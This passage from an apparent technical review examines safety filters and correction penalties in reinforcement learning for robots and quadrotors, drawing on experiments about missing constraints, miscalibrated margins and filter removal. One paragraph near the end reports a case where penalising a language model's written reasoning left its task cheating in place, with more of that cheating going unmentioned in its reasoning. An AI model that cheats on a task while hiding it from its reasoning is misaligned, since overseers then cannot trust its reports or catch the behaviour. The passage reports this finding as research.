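The trained policy's return is guaranteed to be no more than 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of the best safe policy, where P is the probability that the intervention rule would interrupt the best safe policy. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.01, the first term is 2, out of a maximum possible return of 100.

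#### A rule that failed after removal

The requirement that the agent always has an alternative mattered on HalfCheetah, where one part of the robot had to stay within a height range. Wagener and colleagues tried a simple rule that checked only the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule sometimes blocked every available action, so the agent could not learn to avoid interventions. A rule based on planning several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without it.

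### Keeping or removing the filter

Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the same filter, the most permissive one available. Their optimality theorem covers the policy and the filter together, so it guarantees nothing about the policy alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical for robots in competitive games, because the policy learns to cooperate with the filter and to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. On this view, some reliance on the filter is acceptable as long as the filter is always there.

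Kushwaha and Biron provide evidence that a filter is useful even for policies trained without one. They took 120 policies from three other training methods and tested each on 300 new episodes. A policy passed if at most 8 episodes were unsafe, which indicates a true risk below 5% with 95% confidence. Without a filter, 78 policies passed, compared with 114 when a filter was added after training and its safety margin adjusted. The filter barely reduced return on CartPole and the quadrotors, but it lowered plain SAC's average return on the running robots from 7,267 to 543.

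There are practical reasons to remove a filter. Wagener and colleagues mention interventions that rely on heavy planning, which may be possible only during training. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about detailed simulators. Yang and colleagues argue that humanoid robots have too little computing power and too much noise in their state estimates for a runtime filter, and they expect the policy to learn safe responses to noisy observations directly.

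How much computing time is saved by switching the filter off depends heavily on the filter. Kushwaha and Biron's filter took at most about 0.2 milliseconds per step on one processor core, or 1% of the time available at 50 steps per second. The closed-form filter in CBF-RL takes even less, because it needs only a few multiplications once the barrier and its gradient are known. Computing time is a more serious obstacle for predictive filters with long planning horizons.

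The sensing argument is stronger. On the stairs, the G1 could not see the next step, so it could not have calculated the distance that its training filter used. In the obstacle test, however, the robot estimated the obstacles' positions, and a runtime filter could have used those estimates. Yang and colleagues do not compare filtered and unfiltered control under noisy sensing. Their disturbance test added noise to the motion instead, and the filter kept success at 99.0%.

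The penalty is useful even when a filter can run, because it reduces the damage if the filter fails. Suppose a filter stops working in 1% of episodes, regardless of what the policy does. The two-dimensional quadrotor tracking policy, which is unsafe in 2.1% of episodes without a filter, would then be unsafe in about 2 episodes in 10,000. The CartPole balancing policy would be unsafe in about 30 in 10,000. The real benefit may be smaller, since an unusual state can cause the policy and the filter to fail together.

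When a filter cannot run, the designer needs direct evidence about the unfiltered policy. The amount of testing grows quickly with the required level of safety. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes is unsafe takes about 3,000 independent test episodes without a violation. Simulation can supply that many, but the result holds only to the extent that the simulator matches the real system.

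## When the filter's constraints are incomplete or wrong

A correction penalty teaches the policy the filter's boundary, even if that boundary is wrong. If the designer leaves out a constraint, the penalty doesn't cover violations of it. If the filter is too strict, the policy becomes too cautious. If the filter wrongly allows an unsafe action, the penalty for that action is zero, however large the penalty weight is.

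### Missing constraints

Kushwaha and Biron's three-dimensional quadrotor tasks show how policies treat limits that the filter doesn't enforce. The benchmark limits every part of the drone's state, including position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate. The filter enforced only limits on altitude, yaw (the direction the drone faces) and yaw rate when the drone hovered, and only a minimum altitude when it tracked a path.

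In 250 test episodes per task, the policies trained with the filter and the penalty never broke a limit that the filter enforced. The table shows their task return and, in brackets, the share of steps on which they broke any limit, whether or not the filter enforced it. The multiplier is a Lagrange multiplier on violations of all the benchmark's limits, with a budget of 1% of steps.

| Training | Hovering | Tracking |
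|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 222 (7.0%) | 212 (12.2%) |
| Filter and penalty | 223 (6.3%) | 213 (12.6%) |
| Filter, penalty and multiplier | 219 (0.0%) | 204 (0.0%) |
| Multiplier only | 218 (0.0%) | 204 (0.0%) |

The policies trained with the filter and penalty broke the limits that the filter didn't protect about as often as plain SAC did. The filter changed their actions on at most 0.1% of steps, so the penalty was almost always zero and carried no information about those limits.

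The multiplier removed these violations but slightly reduced return. The filtered policies then no longer outperformed policies trained with the multiplier alone, so their earlier lead probably came from breaking limits the filter did not cover. On CartPole, however, adding the filter to the multiplier reduced unsafe episodes from as many as 9.6% to none, because the filter checks every step instead of an average.

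Adding the missing yaw and pitch limits to the filter reduced the share of violating steps on the tracking task from 12.6% to 8.1%, but also lowered the return to 200. The multiplier did better on both measures. Adding a limit on forward velocity failed, and policies broke an enforced constraint in 21% of episodes. A one-step filter has difficulty limiting quantities that an action affects only weakly or only after several steps.

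A correction can even violate a constraint that the filter lacks. Suppose a drone has two rotors whose thrusts must add up to at least 2 to keep it above the ground, and the first rotor overheats if its thrust exceeds 1.2. The filter enforces only the minimum total thrust. If the policy proposes (1, 0), the closest action that the filter allows is (1.5, 0.5), which overheats the first rotor. The penalty then trains the policy towards (1.5, 0.5), although (1, 1) would satisfy both constraints.

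### Over-cautious filters

Filters with formal guarantees tend to be too strict. Krasowski and colleagues explain that verification usually overestimates the set of states an action could lead to, so it may reject a safe action. It never approves an unsafe one, provided the model covers everything the real system can do. Oh and colleagues warn that a safe set that is too small can reduce task return.

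In the one-step task with the reward −(a − 2)², suppose the true limit is 1 but the designer sets the filter's limit to 0.8. The best return under this filter is −(0.8 − 2)² = −1.44, compared with −1 under the true limit. By the invariance argument above, any positive penalty weight makes 0.8 the best proposal for a deterministic policy. Without a penalty, a policy that starts at 5 again stays there, while one that starts at 0 stops just past the filter's limit, for example at 0.85.

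| Trained policy | Proposed action | Return, filter at 0.8 | Return, filter relaxed to 1 | Return, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 0.8 | −1.44 | −1.44 | −1.44 |
| No penalty, started at 5 | 5 | −1.44 | −1 | −9, unsafe |
| No penalty, started at 0 | 0.85 | −1.44 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

The penalized policy keeps the excessive caution it learned from the filter, even after the designer relaxes or removes the filter. The policy that proposes an action of 5 benefits immediately from a relaxed filter, because it always executes the largest action the filter allows. But it is the only one of the three policies that is unsafe without a filter. A designer who expects to relax the filter later, but never to remove it, therefore has a reason to keep the penalty weight w small or to plan for more training.

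More training can correct the error. With the filter's limit at 1, the reward has a slope of 2.4 at 0.8, which pushes the policy up to the new limit. An off-policy algorithm needs fresh data, because its stored steps were recorded under the old filter. For instance, a stored proposal of 0.9 has a reward of −1.44 − 0.01w, but under the relaxed filter its reward would be −1.21.

An overly cautious filter does not lower the return if the best action lies well inside the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron varied the safety margin of their filters after training, and on the quadrotors the return was the same with the original margin as with none. On Walker, where the best safe speed is right at the limit, increasing the margin to two to four times its original size reduced the return from 2,546 to 318.

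A larger margin is not always safer. On CartPole, when the margin was eight times the original, the filter could no longer satisfy all its constraints at once, and every policy failed the safety test.

### Unsafe actions that the filter allows

Suppose the filter's limit is 1.2 while the true limit is still 1. The best penalized policy proposes 1.2 and earns −0.64, compared with −1 for the best safe action. Raising w does not help, because the correction at 1.2 is zero. The task reward therefore draws the policy towards unsafe actions that the filter allows whenever they earn more. The penalty still limits the violation if the filter is later removed, since a policy that proposes 1.2 exceeds the true limit by 0.2, while an unpenalized one might exceed it by 4.

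#### How a calibrated margin failed

Kushwaha and Biron studied such mistakes in filters that learn their model from data. Their Koopman model converts the state into a longer list of features, z, chosen so that the next list is roughly a linear function of the current one and the action:

z′ ≈ Az + Bu.

Each barrier h is linear in z, so the condition on the next h is a linear constraint on the action. To allow for model error, the filter requires the predicted h to exceed its usual minimum by a margin. If the model overestimates the next h by no more than this margin, the real h still meets the condition.

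The margin was set to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data from the policy that collected the training data. It covered far fewer errors on policies trained by reinforcement learning, and only 3% for one quadrotor policy. Coverage was lower the more a policy's actions differed from the collection policy's, with a rank correlation of −0.90 in two-dimensional hovering.

This happened because the data lacked variety. An already trained policy collected it, with only a little random noise added to the policy's actions. In one case, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. A fitting program then cannot separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy chose it.

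For example, suppose the true dynamics are x′ = x + u and the collection policy always chooses u = −0.5x. Three models fit its data perfectly:

| Model | Prediction for x = 2, u = −1 (in the data) | Prediction for x = 2, u = 1 (a new action) |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = x + u (true) | 1 | 3 |
| x′ = 0.5x | 1 | 1 |
| x′ = −u | 1 | −1 |

In the last model, the action's effect has the wrong sign. This also happened for one rotor of the three-dimensional quadrotor, where the estimated effects of the four rotors on vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. A filter with such a model can lower a rotor's thrust when it should raise it, and the penalty would train the policy to do the same.

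#### What restored the coverage

Stronger noise during data collection fixed most of the problem. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.3, in normalized units, brought the estimated rotor effects within 0.1% of the true values in two dimensions and within 25% in three. The table shows the share of errors that the margin covered on trained policies before and after Kushwaha and Biron refitted all these models to the noisier data.

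| Task | Weak noise: median | Weak noise: lowest | Strong noise: median | Strong noise: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

The refit also treated angles as points on a circle. In one episode, the drone's yaw had passed from π to −π, and this apparent jump of 6.15 radians had distorted the whole model.

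Keeping the poor model and enlarging the margin restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13 and became too large for the filter to work. In one case, the largest change in h that the actuators could produce in one step was only 0.71 times the margin, so often no action could satisfy the filter's condition.

On the two running robots, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground, the model stayed poor even with strong noise. For these robots, the training program raised the margin each time it failed to cover an error and lowered it slightly each time it succeeded. The next table compares this method with a fixed margin.

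| | Return | Steps above the speed limit | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, adaptive margin | 2,540 | 2.4% | about 26% |
| Walker, fixed margin | 3,095 | 31.9% | about 10% |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive margin | 2,710 | 0.0% | about 86% |
| HalfCheetah, fixed margin | 3,219 | 72.3% | about 53% |

The fixed margin is much less safe because the filter missed many violations, yet return and correction rate alone make it look better on both robots. The reward on these tasks rises with speed, so the result fits the idea that reward pushes policies towards actions the filter wrongly allows. But Kushwaha and Biron attribute the poor coverage to the model's fit and did not test whether reward pushed the policies towards the model's errors.

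Even 95% coverage leaves about 12 uncovered errors in a 250-step episode. Most are harmless because the executed action usually more than satisfies the barrier condition. To find out how often the errors cause harm, Kushwaha and Biron tested the finished policy and filter together. They fixed a list of margins in advance and applied the 300-episode test described earlier to each, from largest to smallest, using new episodes each time. They stopped at the first margin that failed and kept the last one that passed.

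This procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a margin whose true risk is above 5%, because it can accept one only if the first such margin on the list passes by luck. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but it covers only the tested policy in the tested conditions. All 20 running-robot policies passed at some margin, but only six would have passed a single test at the margin they had trained with.

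### The corridor task

A filter can also fail when its constraints are complete and its margins adequate. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's navigation tasks, a robot had to run along a corridor of width 1 without touching the walls. The filter included every constraint the benchmark scored, and its margins covered at least 97% of model errors on test policies. But policies trained with SAC, the filter and the penalty were unsafe in 26% of episodes.

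The robot can only push along the direction it faces. To avoid a wall, it must first turn and then push, but the filter checks only one step ahead. Suppose the robot faces along the corridor while drifting sideways towards a wall. Pushing forwards or backwards doesn't change the drift, and turning doesn't change it until the robot pushes again. No single action can satisfy the barrier condition or improve on the proposed one, so the correction and the penalty are both close to zero, even though the robot is about to hit the wall.

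| Training | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, filter and penalty | 838 | 26.4% |
| PPO and filter | 701 | 10.4% |
| SAC and multiplier | 834 | 16.4% |
| SAC and violation penalty | 116 | 6.0% |
| Plain SAC | 846 | 66.8% |

The multiplier gave almost the same return as the filter and had fewer unsafe episodes, probably because it responds to actual wall contacts. Larger margins did not help, and none of the five SAC policies trained with the filter passed the safety test even at eight times the original margin. In a similar task, where the robot circled inside a square, all ten filtered policies passed with no margin.

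As a rough check before training, Kushwaha and Biron suggest dividing the largest one-step change in h by the margin and treating a ratio below 2 as a warning. The ratio was 0.91 in the corridor and 1.38 in the square, so the check ranked the tasks correctly but also gave a warning for the square, where the method worked. A predictive filter that plans several steps ahead could turn the robot in time.

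### Avoiding the hazard or avoiding the correction

Suppose two designers each train an agent with the same filter, one that enforces a limit of 0.8. The true limit is 0.9 for one designer and 1 for the other. If breaking the true limit has no effect on the task reward, both agents receive the same states, rewards and penalties. With the same random seed, they learn identical policies. The training data contain no information about the true limit, so the policies can only have learned to avoid corrections.

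When the filter's constraints miss a hazard, that hazard can influence training only through a signal other than the correction penalty. In CBF-RL, for example, the task reward penalizes collisions, so an agent can learn from collisions that the filter fails to prevent. The multiplier on the full cost works the same way.

Penalties have a different weakness when they apply to a description of behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce Google's safety work on one of its large language models in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that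 the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could satisfy that penalty by changing what it wrote about its behaviour. A correction penalty applies to the action itself, so the policy can reduce it only by acting differently, but it does not cover unsafe actions that the filter allows.

To find out how far a policy's learned caution matches the real hazard, a test has to separate the hazard from the filter's boundary.

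#### Changed limits

The designer can move the hazard without changing the policy. A policy that always trained with a limit of 1, and does not receive the limit as an input, will still propose 1 when the true limit drops to 0.8. Yang and colleagues' navigation policies did receive the obstacles' positions, and they avoided most obstacles in new layouts without a filter, so they had learned a rule that carries over to new places. But the filter's boundary had moved with the obstacles throughout training, so the test cannot show what the policies would do if the boundary did not match the obstacles.

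#### Unprotected constraints

The quadrotor results are a test of this kind, and the policies showed no sign of having learned to respect limits that the filter did not enforce. However, the filter intervened so rarely that the policies could learn little from the penalty. In a stronger test, the filter would prevent collisions with some obstacles and ignore others that look the same to the policy. A policy that avoided both kinds would have learned something about obstacles in general. If the ignored obstacles had a different colour, the test would also show whether the policy had learned to tell the two kinds apart.

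#### Perturbed dynamics

Kushwaha and Biron changed the quadrotor's dynamics after training. The table shows the share of episodes in which each policy broke a limit that the filter was meant to enforce. Each cell lists the results for SAC with the filter and penalty, plain SAC, and SAC with a penalty on violations, in that order.

| Task | 5% heavier | 5% lighter | Constant downward force, 3% of weight |
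|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 11%, 63%, 8% | 0%, 98%, 0% | 0%, 41%, 0% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 100%, 100%, 65% | 26%, 61%, 0% | 0%, 18%, 1% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 100%, 100%, 73% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 69%, 16% |

The extra weight did so much damage because it used up half of the narrow range in which thrust could vary. To test whether the learned model was the cause, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it in the filter with the benchmark's physical model, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier three-dimensional drone still broke its altitude limit in every episode. Only the lighter hovering drone improved clearly, with unsafe episodes falling from 26% to 4%.

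The policies trained with a violation penalty handled the extra weight better, possibly because they flew further from the limits. Their lower returns in normal conditions, 214 for hovering and 192 for tracking, fit this explanation.

The filter stayed on for the policies that had trained with it, so these figures do not show how much of the safety came from the policy. Yang and colleagues switched the filter off in their disturbance test, and their best policy's success rate fell by only one percentage point. But random disturbances partly cancel out over time, while extra weight pulls the drone down at every step. Repeating the weight test with the filter off, on policies trained with and without the correction penalty, would show whether the penalty makes a policy more robust to lasting changes.
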